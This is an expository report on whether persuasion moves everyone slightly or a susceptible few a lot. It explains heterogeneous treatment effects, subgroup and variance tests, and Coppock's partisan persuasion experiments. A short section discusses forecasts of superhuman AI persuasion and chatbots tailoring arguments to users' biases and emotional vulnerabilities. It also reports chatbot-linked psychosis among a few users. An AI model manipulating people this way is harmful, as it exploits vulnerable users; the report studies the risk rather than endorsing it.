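# Whether persuasion moves everyone about equally or mainly a susceptible few

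## The question and the distinctions it needs

Persuasion is the attempt to change what people believe, want or do with messages. Political scientists, psychologists and advertisers usually measure it by showing a message to some people and not to others, then comparing the two groups' averages. The same average difference could result from a message that shifts nearly everyone a little or from one that shifts a few people a lot and leaves the rest where they were. Chatbots have made this distinction more pressing because they can talk with each user separately for hours and keep a record of what that user has told them.

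Two hypothetical populations of 100 people each read the same message in favour of a claim. Everyone rates how likely the claim is to be true, from 0 to 100, before and after reading it. In the even population, each person's rating rises by 2 points. In the concentrated population, 4 people's ratings rise by 50 points and the other 96 don't change. Ratings rise by a total of 200 points in each population, so the average effect is 2 points in both, and a researcher who published only the average would report the same result for both.

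In the even population, hardly anyone would notice a change of mind. If the ratings started out spread evenly along the scale, about two people, those who began just below 50, would go from doubting the claim to believing it. In the concentrated population, all four of the people who moved would start at 50 or below and end at 50 or above, because each climbed 50 points on a 100-point scale. Relatives would notice a change that large, such as a move from 20 to 70.

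*Causal quartets* (Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy, 2023) makes the same point with four graphs that share an average effect of 0.1. The effect is constant in the first graph and varies between 0 and 0.2 in the second. In the third it is positive for some people and negative for others, and in the fourth it is zero for most people and large for a small subset. In the paper's medical example, a doctor expected a drug to raise survival among high-risk coronavirus patients by 25 percentage points. Each patient either lives or dies, so the 25 points can only be an average. Out of 1,000 patients, perhaps 300 would live and 450 would die with or without the drug, and it would save the other 250. Or it might save 350 and kill 100, which gives the same average. A person can become 2 points more confident of an opinion, but a vote is more like survival, because a person either casts it for a candidate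 or does not.

### The terms

The average effect of a message is the mean difference in an outcome between people who receive it and people who do not, when chance decides who receives it. The individual effect is the difference the message makes to one person. In the usual notation, Y(1) is the rating a person would give after reading the message and Y(0) is the rating that person would give without it, so the individual effect is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this effect, because a person either reads the message or does not, and, as *Feature selection in stratification estimators of causal effects* (2022) notes, seeing one of the two outcomes rules out seeing the other. The individual effects in the two populations above could be listed only because those populations are invented.

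Comparing a person's ratings before and after a message does not show how much the message changed that person's view. A rating can rise between Monday and Friday because of the message or because of news on Wednesday.

A subgroup effect is the average effect among people who share a measured trait, such as party, age or trust in AI. Statisticians call it a conditional average treatment effect. *Causal Inference* (2025) defines it as E{Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x}, the mean individual effect among people whose trait X has the value x. Researchers can compute the effect among Republicans, for example, only if they recorded each person's party.

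Heterogeneity is variation in effects from person to person. The even population has none, while in the concentrated population the standard deviation of individual effects is about 9.8 points, nearly five times the average. Heterogeneity can also be mild, as when half the people move 1 point and half move 3. People may even move in opposite directions, and if half rise by 12 points and half fall by 8, the average is still 2. Researchers call movement away from the message backlash, or backfire.

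A distribution of effects has a heavy tail, in the loose sense used here, when a small share of people account for a large share of the total effect or show effects far above the average. Statisticians also have a stricter definition, based on how slowly the probability of extreme values falls away. In the concentrated population, 4% of the people account for all of the effect.

Susceptibility is how far a person moves in response to a given amount of persuasion, whatever the message. Dose is that amount, measured in messages, hours or weeks. A gullible person who sees one advertisement and a stubborn person who spends a month with a skilled arguer may well move equally far.

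### Three questions that sound like one

The question of whether persuasion works about equally on everyone can mean at least three things: whether groups differ in how much persuasion moves them, whether different people respond best to different messages, or whether a very small number of people have extreme responses. People easily confuse these meanings, and answering one question doesn't answer the others.

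We can see why with more invented numbers. Each population below has 50 older and 50 younger people, and a sender can choose between message X and message Y. The figures are average effects in points per recipient.

| Population | Older people: X, Y | Younger people: X, Y | Best single message, sent to all | Each age group's better message | X, sent to older people only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
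| Uniform | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Unequal groups | 3, 1.5 | 1, 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Matched messages | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Rare few | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Where the groups are unequal, older people move three times as far as younger people, but X is the better message for both, and no one needs to respond extremely. With matched messages, each age group averages 2 points across the two messages, so neither is more susceptible overall, but each responds more to a different message. In the rare-few population, two people in each age group move 50 points with either message and no one else moves. Its row is identical to the uniform population's, so comparing the two age groups, however large the sample, would not show whether everyone moved slightly or four people moved a lot.

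*Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2021) makes the best-known claim in the field, that Republicans and Democrats, and most other groups that disagree, respond to persuasive information in the same direction and by about the same amount. On a graph, the opinions of two such groups would rise in parallel lines from different starting heights. The hypothesis has a strong form, that information has exactly the same effect on everyone, and a weak form, that no group moves backwards while another moves forwards. Coppock considers the strong form trivially easy to refute and defends a position in between, that the differences are mostly too small to matter politically. The claim covers facts and arguments but not cues about which party supports what, which can push partisans in opposite directions.

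The evidence for parallel movement compares group averages. Those averages could move in parallel even in a country like the concentrated population, provided the four people were spread evenly across the parties. The evidence therefore doesn't contradict the reports of a small number of chatbot users who came to hold false beliefs with great confidence. But those reports cannot establish that any party or age group is more persuadable than another.

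Even when comparing groups, the answer to which one moved further can depend on how change is measured. If support for a policy rises from 20% to 30% in one group and from 60% to 75% in another, the second group gained more percentage points, but support grew by half in the first and by only a quarter in the second. Coppock warns that such comparisons are sensitive to the choice of scale, and that it is often unclear which change is bigger. People near the end of a scale also have less room to move in that direction, so someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can rise by only 5 points.

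### Tailoring and targeting

A sender who knows something about the audience can tailor a message or target it. Tailoring means fitting the content to the recipient, and targeting means choosing the recipients, whether or not the content changes. The University of Oxford's *Effectiveness of large language models in political microtargeting assessed in new study* gives an example of tailoring in which a 28-year-old non-religious liberal woman with a degree and a 61-year-old religious conservative man who left education after high school receive very different messages. A campaign that sent both of them the same leaflet and skipped their neighbours would be targeting without tailoring.

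Researchers use "targeting" and "tailoring" inconsistently. In health communication, *A Multimedia Interactive Education System for Prostate Cancer Patients* reports a proposal to call a message "targeted" when it addresses a subgroup and "tailored" when it addresses one person's characteristics, so the terms differ in how finely the sender divides the audience. Political researchers often say "targeting" for what this report calls tailoring. MIT News' *Study*, for example, calls an advertisement targeted when a model has matched it to the viewer's traits. "Microtargeting" usually covers both activities. The definition in *The Complexities of AI for Social Good*, for instance, includes both selecting individuals by their personal data and sending them personalized material.

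Tailoring and targeting depend on different facts about people. The gain from tailoring is the average effect when each person gets the message that works best on them, minus the average effect of the best single message sent to everyone. This comparison is demanding but right, because beating a mediocre single message proves little when the sender could have picked a better one. In the matched-messages population, the gain is 3 − 2, or 1 point. If the same message works best on everyone, the gain is zero, even if some people move much further than others. The gain from targeting is the average effect among the chosen recipients minus the average effect in the whole population. It is zero when everyone moves equally far.

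Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) write in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* that microtargeting relies on different groups responding in different ways to different messages. If old and young people, for example, rank the messages identically and move by the same amount, a persuader would gain nothing from knowing everyone's age or from having a better system to analyze that information.

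This limit has two exceptions. First, the sender may care about something other than points of opinion. A campaign can sensibly spend its money in a marginal district where voters are no more persuadable than anywhere else, because a changed vote counts for more there. Second, the limit applies only to traits on which the groups are alike. In the rare-few population, targeting by age gains nothing, but a sender who could pick out the four people would get 50 points per message instead of 2, without tailoring the message. Whether any usable trait identifies such people is a separate, empirical question.

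Some signs of susceptibility are easy to collect. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalized AI advice, points out that asking people for their opinion in advance also reveals whose views have the most room to change. A chatbot that asks for a user's opinion to tailor its answer therefore also collects some evidence of whether trying to persuade that user is worthwhile.

### How an outcome becomes concentrated

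Suppose an investigator finds the concentrated pattern in real life: four people out of 100 now believe something false with great confidence, and the other 96 do not. The four may be unusually susceptible, but two other histories would produce the same pattern.

Unequal doses of persuasion can move a few people far more than the rest, even when everyone is equally susceptible. Suppose every hour of conversation with a persuasive chatbot moves anyone by half a point, and these effects add up. If four people out of 100 spend 100 hours each and the rest never open the program, the four move 50 points and the other 96 don't move. Real persuasion surely does not add up so neatly, but very unequal use is enough to produce this kind of pattern. Coppock raises a version of this worry about opinion polls, noting that when two groups drift apart over the years, nobody can be sure they were hearing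 the same messages.

In the other possible history, four people were already developing a psychotic illness and would have reached the same conviction without the chatbot. Their ratings rose by 50 points, but the chatbot's effect on each of them was zero.

In practice the three will often occur together. A person in a manic episode may sleep little and talk to a chatbot all night, which raises the dose, and may also weigh evidence badly, which raises susceptibility. The illness would then be only part of the cause. The remedies still differ. Limiting session length reduces the dose, but would do little for someone who can be persuaded in a single evening.

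### Forecasts of superhuman persuasion

Much of the current interest in these distinctions comes from predictions about AI. The one usually cited is from an October 2023 post by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. He expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (quoted in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*), and added that this might lead to some very strange outcomes. He did not elaborate on them, according to Fox News' *Artificial intelligence can minimize hackers' damage to critical infrastructure*.

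The post does not mention personal data, but others have described how AI could use it to persuade people. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots, trained on text to produce text) that can identify which arguments and emotional appeals will work on a user from that user's values, biases and emotional vulnerabilities. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) refers to widespread concern that AI will "microtarget" its arguments at specific individuals. Tailoring arguments in this way makes them more persuasive only if people differ in what persuades them.

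An AI system could be a superhuman persuader without any of that. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) attribute frontier systems' current advantage over expert humans to how quickly they deliver large amounts of information. That would work as well in the uniform population as in any other.

Altman has since drawn a contrast similar to that between the even and the concentrated population. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he said chatbot-related psychosis was a very tiny thing but not zero, affecting perhaps "a few basis points of people" who are close to losing their grip on reality. He was more worried that a single model talking with the whole world might subtly convince everyone of something, with no intention behind it. The interviewer, the economist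 Tyler Cowen, replied that people are pretty hard to persuade. Altman also passed on a warning that propaganda works on everybody and that anyone who feels immune has not met the right message yet, which is the basic argument for tailoring messages.

A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point. In a service with a billion users, one basis point is 100,000 people.

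## What a randomized experiment can and cannot show about differences between people

A randomized experiment is a natural first step for finding out whether a few people in every ten thousand respond to a message far more than everyone else. The researcher randomly assigns each person i either to get the message (Zᵢ = 1) or to a control group (Zᵢ = 0), then records one rating. Each person has two "potential outcomes", which are the rating they would give after getting the message, Yᵢ(1), and the rating they would give without it, Yᵢ(0). The recorded rating is ZᵢYᵢ(1) + (1 − Zᵢ)Yᵢ(0), so the researcher sees only one of the two and cannot calculate the message's effect on that person, τᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0).

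### Why randomization gives the average but not the distribution

The mean effect is the mean of Y(1) minus the mean of Y(0), because the average of the differences equals the difference between the averages. Since the researcher assigns the message at random, the treated group's ratings are a random sample of everyone's Y(1), and the control group's are a random sample of everyone's Y(0). The researcher can therefore estimate the two means separately and subtract, without knowing which Y(1) belongs with which Y(0).

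How the effects spread around their mean depends on how people's ratings without the message pair with their ratings with it. Suppose five people would rate a claim 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 without a message, and 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, in some order, with it. Everyone could rise by 10, or the person at 0 could jump to 50 while the other four stay the same. Both cases produce the same lists of ratings, so even an experiment on a million such people could not show which had happened.

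In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes, even infinite data would not reveal what share of people a change harms, except in degenerate cases. If the click rate on a page is 50% both before and after a redesign, the redesign may have affected nobody, or it may have won over half the users and driven away the other half.

A randomized experiment can limit the possible share of people a message moved in each direction. Say 40% of a control group supports a policy, against 42% of people who read a message for it. The share whom the message turned against the policy could be anything from 0 to 40%, and the share it won over is always 2 points higher. Data on background traits can narrow this range. If the message raises support from 5% to 7% in one half of the population and from 75% to 77% in the other, Kallus's formula cuts the maximum share turned against the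 policy from 40% to 14%.

The gap matters for the persuasion rate, a statistic that economists often report. This is the share of people not already convinced whom a message wins over. In this example, the rate is 2 out of 60, or 3.3%, if the message drives nobody away, but it could be as high as 70% if it drives some people away. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, found that a commonly used measure does not in general estimate the persuasion rate of any population.

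For ratings on a scale, the Makarov bounds are the tightest general limits on the share of people with effects below a given size. *Identifying the Distribution of Treatment Effects under Support Restrictions* (2014) describes them as often too wide to be informative. If both groups' ratings follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 30 and means 2 points apart, the share of people who rose by more than 50 points could be anywhere from 0 to 42%. The top of that range requires many other people to fall a long way. If nobody moves backwards, an average rise of 2 points allows at most 4% of people to rise by 50, because those 4% already account for the whole average. Most of the narrowing therefore comes from assuming that there is no backlash, which the experiment cannot check person by person.

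### Comparing subgroups

Researchers usually look for differences by estimating the message's effect in two groups, such as men and women, and subtracting one estimate from the other. Statisticians call the result an interaction. In a randomized experiment, this method requires few assumptions if the researcher measured the trait before the message, but it requires many participants.

Estimating a difference in effect between two equal groups as precisely, relative to its size, as the average effect takes 16 times as many people if the difference is half the size of the average effect. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). With N people split evenly between treatment and control, and an outcome whose standard deviation is σ, the standard error of the average effect is 2σ/√N. The standard error of the difference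 between the two groups' effects is twice as large, 4σ/√N. Since the difference is also half the size of the average effect, its ratio of signal to noise is four times worse, and making up for that takes 4², or 16, times as many people.

If the average effect is 2 points and the standard deviation is 30, an experiment needs about 7,000 people for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. It needs about 113,000, or 16 times as many, for the same chance of detecting that one group moves 2.5 points and the other 1.5. The multiple falls to 4 if the groups move 3 points and 1 point, and to 1 if they move 4 points and 0. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* also warns that the required sample size depends on the interaction's shape, and sorts the possible shapes into 12 types.

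A study that recruits only the 7,000 has about a 10% chance of detecting the 1-point difference. If the result is significant, the estimate will on average be more than three times the true difference, because only an exaggerated estimate could be significant in a study that small. Small studies therefore tend to report either no difference between groups or a large one.

A finding of "no significant difference" between groups is also weaker evidence of equal effects than it sounds. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an effect that was numerically larger among Democrats than among Republicans, with a p-value of 0.40 for the difference. Equal effects would often produce a p-value that high, but so would a modest real difference. The confidence interval around the difference is more useful because it gives the largest gap compatible with the data.

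Measured effects can also differ between groups because of the outcome scale. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects and Causal Mechanisms* (2024) simulates an experiment in which a message about greenhouse gas regulation shifts the underlying attitudes of Democrats and Republicans by the same amount. When the survey records only support or opposition, the measured effects differ by party because one party has more people close to switching from opposition to support.

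This arithmetic does not cover differences within a group. In the rare-few population, where 4% of each group move 50 points and nobody else moves, the true interaction is zero, and even a perfect estimate of it would not reveal the 4%. Adding traits such as sex and education does not help if the 4% are spread evenly across those too.

Some experiments have found that effects vary even within subgroups. Ding, Feller and Miratrix (2014), in *Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation*, reanalysed a randomized trial of Head Start, the US federal preschool programme, using vocabulary scores from 3,586 children. They allowed the effect to differ by age, by whether the child was learning two languages and by whether the child had started with weak academic skills, and still found significant variation (p = 0.003). Cai and Wang (2022), in *A Systematic Paradigm for Detecting, Surfacing,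 and Characterizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects (HTE)*, studied a change to ad ranking at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. They ranked user traits by how well each explained the variation in the change's effects. The best trait, how many days in the past week a user had watched a recommended story, explained at most about 19% of the variation.

### Causal forests

A causal forest automates the search for subgroups. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, developed it from the random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. *United in Currency, Divided in Growth* (2026), a study of the euro, describes the procedure. For each tree, the program draws a random sample of participants and finds the trait and cut-off, say age 52, that divide the sample into the two groups in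 which the effects differ most. It splits each group again in the same way until it reaches small groups called leaves. The forest's estimate for a person is an average over the trees.

With so many possible splits, some will show large differences in effect by chance. The method guards against this with "honest" estimation, which uses one part of the sample to choose the splits and another to estimate the effects. A split that fitted only noise in the first part should show little difference in the second.

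A causal forest assumes that, among people with the same measured traits, who received the message is unrelated to how they would respond, which random assignment guarantees. But the forest estimates an average effect for people with given traits, so, like simpler comparisons, it can't show how the effect varies among people who share those traits. If the 4% who moved 50 points have no measured trait in common, the average effect in each leaf is about 2 points, and the forest predicts 2 points for everyone, including them. This limit also applies to the election experiments in which researchers have fitted causal forests to voters' conversations with chatbots. If the 4% do share a trait, such as a history of mania, the forest can use it only if the survey included a question about it.

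### Comparing the spread of the two groups

Researchers can test whether effects vary between people without choosing a trait to compare them on. If a message moved everyone by the same amount, it would shift the treated group's ratings without changing their spread, so a difference in variance between the treated and control groups means that effects vary. *Optimal Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) notes that a change in variance may be easier to detect than separate effects in several small user segments, even when the average barely changes.

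Equal variances prove much less. The relevant identity is

Var(Y(1)) = Var(Y(0)) + Var(τ) + 2 Cov(Y(0), τ).

The last term is the covariance between people's effects and the ratings they would have given anyway, which this kind of experiment cannot measure. If people who would have given low ratings move up most, the term is negative and can completely cancel the variation in effects, as it does in the example of the five people. *On the Relationship between Treatment Effect Heterogeneity and the Variability Ratio* (Volkmann, 2020) shows that when the two groups have equal standard deviations, the standard deviation of the effects can be anything from zero to twice that of the control group. If the control group's standard deviation is 30 points, the upper limit is 60.

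Even with large samples, psychiatric researchers have had trouble telling whether a drug helps everybody about equally. Volkmann, Volkmann and Müller (2020), in *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression*, pooled 169 trials with 58,687 patients and found that outcomes were spread very similarly on antidepressants and on placebo. A drug that helps everybody about equally would produce that result, but so could one that helps most the patients who would fare worst on placebo. *Understanding variability* describes a team that first reported that responses varied less on antipsychotics than on placebo, then reanalysed the same 17,202 patients and reported the opposite. The team had first assumed that drug and placebo responses were positively correlated, but in the reanalysis it used evidence that the correlation was negative.

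*Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation* (2016) points out that if the treated group has a smaller variance than the control group, the effects must be negatively correlated with the control outcomes. Persuasion studies on a 0-to-100 scale are prone to this because people near 100 have almost no room to rise. Cai and Wang found unequal variances at Snap more often for measures with a ceiling, such as the number of days a user was active.

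This comparison, like comparisons between groups, depends on the choice of scale. The problem is quite general. Ding and colleagues prove a theorem, due to G.E.H. Reuter, that if the treated distribution lies entirely above the control distribution, some rescaling of the outcome makes the two differ by a constant shift.

### How many people a variance comparison needs

In a hypothetical experiment, the control group's ratings have a standard deviation of 30, and so a variance of 900, and the effects of persuasion are unrelated to people's starting ratings. If 4% of people move 50 points and the rest do not move, the variance of the effects is 0.04 × 0.96 × 50², or 96. Adding this to 900 gives the treated group's variance, 996.

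To test whether the two variances differ, a researcher can divide the logarithm of their ratio, here 0.101, by its standard error. Cai and Wang use the standard error √((κ₁ − 1)/n₁ + (κ₀ − 1)/n₀), where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people in the two arms and κ is kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. If outcomes in both arms follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3, the standard error with n people per arm is about 2/√n. With 1,000 people per arm, the expected result is 1.6 standard errors, below the conventional threshold of 1.96, and the researcher would detect the difference about 36% of the time. With 5,000 per arm, the expected result is 3.6 standard errors and the detection rate is about 95%.

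A smaller susceptible group is far harder to detect. If everyone moves 1.95 points and 0.1% of people move a further 50, the average effect is again 2 points, but the variance rises by only 2.5, from 900 to 902.5. A researcher would need about 2 million people per arm to have an even chance of finding a significant difference in variance.

A rating taken before the message helps a great deal, because the researcher can subtract the part of each final rating that the first one predicts. Suppose this cuts the residual standard deviation from 30 to 10. The message then raises the variance from 100 to 102.5, and about 25,000 people per arm are enough for an even chance of detecting the increase.

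These figures are based on a normal approximation to the ratings, which is less accurate when the distribution has a heavy tail. The following corrections use the treated group's actual kurtosis in the formula.

| Who moves, and residual standard deviation | People per arm for a 50% chance, bell curve | Same, corrected for the tail | People per arm for an 80% chance, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
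| 4% move 50 points; 30 | 1,500 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| All move 1.95, 0.1% a further 50; 30 | 2 million | 2 million | 4.1 million |
| All move 1.95, 0.1% a further 50; 10 | 25,000 | 29,000 | 59,000 |

The tail itself does little harm to the estimates, even though the whole signal in the last row comes from about 29 people in the treated arm, out of a sample of 29,000. The figures depend much more on the other assumptions.

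Cutting the residual standard deviation from 30 to 10 requires a correlation of about 0.94 between first and final ratings, which is very high for a single survey question. The residuals also may not follow a bell curve, since many people repeat their first answer and a few click carelessly. If the kurtosis were 9 in both arms, rather than the 3 of a bell curve, the researcher would need about 100,000 people per arm instead of 25,000.

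The assumption that effects are unrelated to starting ratings matters even more. Nobody above 50 can rise 50 points on a 100-point scale, so people who move that far must start at 50 or below. Suppose the population averages 50 and the susceptible 4% start at an average of 25. The covariance term is then −100, and the treated variance is 900 + 96 − 100, or 896. This is so close to the untreated variance of 900 that comparing the two would barely reveal the susceptible 4%, and a larger sample would not fix that. Asking for ratings beforehand largely solves this problem, because the researcher can then compare how far people moved.

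The variance can clearly differ between the treated and control groups even without a tail of highly susceptible people. If half the people rise by 12 points and half fall by 8, the treated variance is 1,000, almost the same as the 996 in the concentrated population.

Tests based on ranks come closer to showing how many people moved a lot. *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues, 2021) shows how to put confidence limits on the largest individual effect and on the share of people whose effects exceed any threshold. For example, the researcher assumes that at most ten treated people gained more than 5 points, then subtracts from the treated ratings the effects that best explain away the result under that assumption. If the treated group still ranks too high for chance, the researcher concludes that more than ten people did.

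An experiment can put a minimum on the share of people who benefited, but that minimum can depend heavily on how the test weights high ranks. Kim, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics*, reanalysed an experiment on training 233 teachers about electric circuits. Depending on the weighting, the minimum was as low as 21% of the teachers or as high as 52%. Combining the tests gave a minimum of 50%, but only 31% to 34% when they accounted for randomization within each site. If a message strongly affects only 0.1% of people, the minimum will usually be zero, because a person whom the message moved from 20 to 70 looks just like someone in the control group who was at 70 all along.

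### Treating the same person more than once

To learn whether some people reliably respond more than others, a researcher can give each person both the treatment and the placebo, each at least twice. *Response heterogeneity* explains that the repetition is essential because a single difference between a person's treated and untreated scores mixes the treatment's effect on that person with ordinary fluctuation. *Inter-individual differences in the blood pressure lowering effects of dietary nitrate* used this design with 15 participants and took the correlation between their first and second responses as a sign of stable individual differences. With so few people, it could not reliably distinguish correlations below 0.44 from zero.

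In the concentrated population, the variance of the effects is 96. If each rating fluctuates with a standard deviation of 10, the noise in each response has a variance of 200, so the expected correlation is 96/296, or 0.32. A trial of that size would probably not detect it. For the 0.1% tail, the expected correlation is about 0.01.

The design assumes that a treatment wears off before the next one begins. This is reasonable for beetroot juice but doubtful for psychotherapy. It is also doubtful for persuasion, because someone convinced by an argument cannot go back to not having heard it. Some persuasion researchers have instead shown each person messages on several unrelated issues, but they must then assume that susceptibility carries over from one issue to another.

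### Counting rare cases

An experiment cannot detect highly susceptible people if its sample contains none, whatever statistical technique it uses. If one person in 1,000 is highly susceptible, the chance that an arm of 1,000 people contains none of them is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or 37%.

Researchers who see no cases can still set an upper limit on the rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n people is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting operations without complications. Zero cases in 1,000 people are compatible with a rate of up to 0.3%, which would be 3 million people in a service with a billion users. To lower the limit to one basis point (0.01%), researchers would have to see no cases in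 30,000 people.

Drug regulators use the same rule, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it works within subgroups. An experiment with 30,000 participants might include 50 with a history of psychosis. If none of the 50 is harmed, the rate of harm among such people could still be as high as 6%.

### Who is missing, and for how long

The rule of three applies only to the kind of people sampled. Most persuasion experiments recruit from online survey panels, whose members sign up, read instructions and answer questions for small payments. Someone having a psychotic or manic episode is unlikely to do this. Suppose highly susceptible people are one in 1,000 of the population but join panels at a tenth of the usual rate. They would then make up about one in 10,000 participants, and an experimental arm of 10,000 people would have a 37% chance of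 including none.

The evidence is also weaker when many participants drop out. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city survey in which nobody reports a burglary, which is much better evidence that burglary is rare if 99% of residents responded than if 10% did. The treatment may also cause people to drop out. If a conversation with a chatbot leaves one participant so absorbed or distressed that they never return for the follow-up survey, the researcher loses the case that mattered, and random assignment does not prevent this. Kim and colleagues list missing outcomes among the problems that their rank tests do not yet handle.

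Persuasion experiments are also limited by their length. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of zero harms to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. A persuasion experiment often exposes people to one message or about ten minutes of conversation. At the half a point per hour imagined earlier, ten minutes would add less than a tenth of a point. If ten thousand participants each talk to a chatbot for ten minutes, none of them has a long exchange, even though their total of about 1,700 hours equals that of 17 people who spend 100 hours each. Any process that takes weeks, such as losing sleep or withdrawing from friends who disagree, has no time to begin. The experimenter also sets the length of the conversation, whereas at home people decide for themselves whether to keep talking for weeks.

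## Experiments with political messages across parties and demographic groups

Most of the evidence on whether some political groups are easier to persuade than others comes from short randomized experiments. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Coppock bases his claim that groups move in parallel on 23 survey experiments, some his own and others that he repeated or reanalysed. An op-ed or a video typically moves opinion by about five percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation, and a third to a half of the effect remains after ten days. He considers a gap between parties of, for example, 3 points against 5 too small to matter politically.

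### The flat-tax experiment

Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby tested a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed in which Rand Paul, a Republican senator then running for president, proposed replacing the US tax code with a flat tax of 14.5%. One group read the op-ed and a control group did not, and both then rated their support for a flat tax from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly favor). The participants were 860 people from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 518 policy professionals, such as Washington staffers, journalists and lawyers. The researchers asked everyone again ten days later.

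| Sample and party | Immediate effect (standard error) | Effect after ten days (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, Republicans | 1.13 (0.20) | 0.91 (0.22) |
| Mechanical Turk, Democrats | 0.54 (0.15) | 0.32 (0.15) |
| Policy professionals, Republicans | 0.52 (0.25) | 0.18 (0.25) |
| Policy professionals, Democrats | 0.29 (0.20) | 0.13 (0.20) |

All four groups moved towards the flat tax. Coppock calls this clear evidence of persuasion in parallel, with some mild differences in size.

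The differences were larger on Mechanical Turk, where Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats at first and nearly three times as far after ten days. The immediate gap is 0.59 points with a standard error of √(0.20² + 0.15²), or 0.25, so it is 2.4 standard errors from zero and unlikely to be chance. Among the professionals, the gap of 0.23 points could easily be chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that neither party moved backwards, but much weaker evidence that they moved equally. Republicans also liked the flat tax more to begin with, so the op-ed widened the gap between the parties while persuading both.

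Part of the gap may come from a party cue, because the op-ed identifies Paul as a Republican from Kentucky. Coppock argues that the op-ed worked mostly through its arguments, since Paul was trying to distinguish his plan from those of his Republican rivals.

### The case against backfire

Coppock mainly disputes the belief that contrary evidence makes people hold their views more strongly. In 1956, Leon Festinger and colleagues, who had studied a cult whose predicted doomsday did not arrive, wrote that committed believers often become even more convinced when faced with undeniable evidence against their beliefs. In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper reported that supporters and opponents of capital punishment moved further apart after seeing the same evidence. Later theories of motivated reasoning, in which people interpret evidence to fit the conclusions they want, made this reaction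 seem almost normal.

Coppock argues that the evidence for backfire comes from weak research designs, and that stronger designs reverse the conclusions. He and Andrew Guess repeated the 1979 capital punishment study with 682 online participants. They asked people to judge how much their own views had changed, as the original study had, but also measured the views directly. Coppock concluded that the original claim was wrong. None of the experiments in his book found backfire. He also cites Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood, who randomized more than fifty factual corrections of misinformation and found no cases. He accepts that other researchers have reported some, and that backfire has probably happened at times.

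Backfire is rare, but Coppock thinks it seems common because people, including researchers, often mistake dislike of a message or messenger for failure to be persuaded. In Coppock's imaginary example, an uncle at Thanksgiving dinner lectures a progressive relative about the need for a wall on the Mexican border. Had the uncle stayed away, the relative's support for the wall would have been 2 out of 100, support for other spending on border security 20, and liking for the uncle 90. After the lecture, they are 1, 25 and 8. The relative leaves furious and feels unpersuaded, despite having moved 5 points towards the uncle on border spending.

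The relative's opinion of the wall moved backwards by one point. Coppock attributes this to a group cue, because the dinner led the relative to associate the wall more closely with people they dislike. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since a defender could attribute almost any backward movement to a cue. A clean test needs a message with no hint of which side supports it.

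### Fifty-nine experiments with campaign advertisements

Results from one op-ed cannot show whether groups respond alike to political messages in general. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, ran the same kind of experiment throughout the 2016 US presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks, the polling company YouGov supplied 1,000 or 2,000 people. Some watched one or two current campaign ads, others watched a car insurance ad, and all then answered a short survey. In total, they tested 49 ads in 59 experiments on 34,000 people.

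On average, an ad moved ratings of a candidate by 0.05 points in the intended direction on a five-point favorability scale. It moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The many similar experiments also showed how publication bias could mislead readers. If journals had published only the statistically significant favorability results, readers would have seen one large success and three failures, and theorists might have invented an explanation for each.

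The standard deviation of the average effect across experiments was 0.07 points for favorability and 2 percentage points for vote choice. Coppock and colleagues estimated these figures by removing the variation expected from sampling error from the variation among the 59 results. The figures measure differences between experiments and can't show how much effects differ from person to person. If every ad moved one viewer in 80 by four points and left the others unchanged, the true average effect would be 0.05 points in every experiment, and the standard deviation between experiments would be zero.

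Democrats moved 0.035 points further than Republicans on favorability, with a standard error of 0.035, and independents were no easier to move than partisans. These gaps are tiny, but so is the average effect, so the groups could not differ by many points unless the messages backfired in one of them. If the true effects were 0.075 points for Democrats and 0.025 for Republicans, Democrats would be three times as persuadable, but the study would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting the difference. It is therefore strong evidence against large differences in points, but only weak evidence against one group being several times as persuadable as another.

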